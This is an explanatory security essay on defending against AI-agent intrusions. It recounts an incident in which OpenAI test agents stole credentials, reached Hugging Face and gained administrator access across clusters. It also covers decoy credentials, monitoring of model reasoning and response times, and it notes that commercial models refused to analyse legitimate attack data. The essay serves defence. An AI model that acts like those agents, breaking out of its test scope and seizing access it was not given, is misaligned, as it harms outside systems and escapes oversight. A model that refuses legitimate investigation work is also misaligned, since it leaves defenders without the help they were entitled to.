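Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs, is more robust because it restricts what even a valid credential can access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends it together with short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of the accounts that software uses. But someone has to administer the identity provider, and an attacker who takes over that administrator's account can rewrite everyone else's permissions.

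Monitoring should not depend on the system it monitors. In October 2023, attackers stole a token from Okta and used it to enter the Okta system of its customer Cloudflare, an internet company. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare's own security team detected the intrusion and contained it before it affected any customer information or systems. Okta was the weak point in this incident, but it later defended itself successfully as a customer against the Drift hackers.

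Decoy credentials are another form of separate monitoring. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends placing fake accounts and keys throughout the network because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so its use is a strong warning even if every other login looks normal. Decoys also avoid many of the false alarms that limit malware detectors.

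These measures address most of the objection for stolen credentials, but less of it for a flaw like the one in Entra ID, where an intruder could have impersonated an administrator and might have left nothing in the logs. A company can reduce that risk by protecting its most sensitive systems and its backups with a login that the main identity provider does not control. This loses some of the convenience of central management, so it makes sense only for a few systems.

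### Can people respond fast enough?

OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to its timeline, the first theft of credentials was far quicker, with live credentials on the agents' shared message board by 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after a server first disclosed its settings.

The agent-run attacks that Unit 42 and Google reported also took hours rather than days. These are striking cases that companies chose to publicise, so they show what is possible, not how fast a typical intruder moves.

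Agents also try far more actions than a person could. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, 7,677 took place on 11 July, an average of 5.3 a minute. At that rate, an agent could take about 1,280 actions in the four hours that malware kept its access in the earlier zero-trust example.

The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off access on the Monday. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the time inside Hugging Face's systems at about two and a half days. Several security tools raised alerts, but these were not given high enough priority during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

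Faster alerts would not have helped OpenAI much if staff still judged the agents' activity to be acceptable. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI took the package service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

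OpenAI has therefore changed its rules as well as its tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and companies facing an outside attacker cannot usually read the attacker's reasoning.

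If defenders took an hour to respond, the agents could still perform about 320 actions at the pace of 11 July. An hour is long enough to steal the first credentials, but the agents needed 13 hours to gain control of several clusters. Human response can therefore still limit an intrusion of this kind if somebody with the authority to act is on duty.

An SC Media opinion piece argues that defence at human speed has failed. Sophos, a security company, maintains that established measures such as strong identity checks and containment still decide the outcome if the organisation rehearses a fast response. The incidents support Sophos on prevention. Okta's IP address limits blocked the stolen Drift token immediately, and narrow permissions stopped an agent at Hugging Face without anyone having to notice it.

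People need the most help with investigation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical. With AI analysis, the company did in hours what would usually take days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A company that plans to rely on AI in an emergency needs to test beforehand whether its chosen model will analyse attack data.

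Deliberate attacks of this kind are also appearing. Fortune (2026) reports that in July the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. Against such an attacker, a company can let software take easily reversible steps, such as suspending a token or requiring a new login, and leave decisions like shutting down a cluster to people. An employee who loses a session by mistake can log in again within a minute, but an hour's delay in revoking a stolen administrator token may mean rebuilding every server it could reach.
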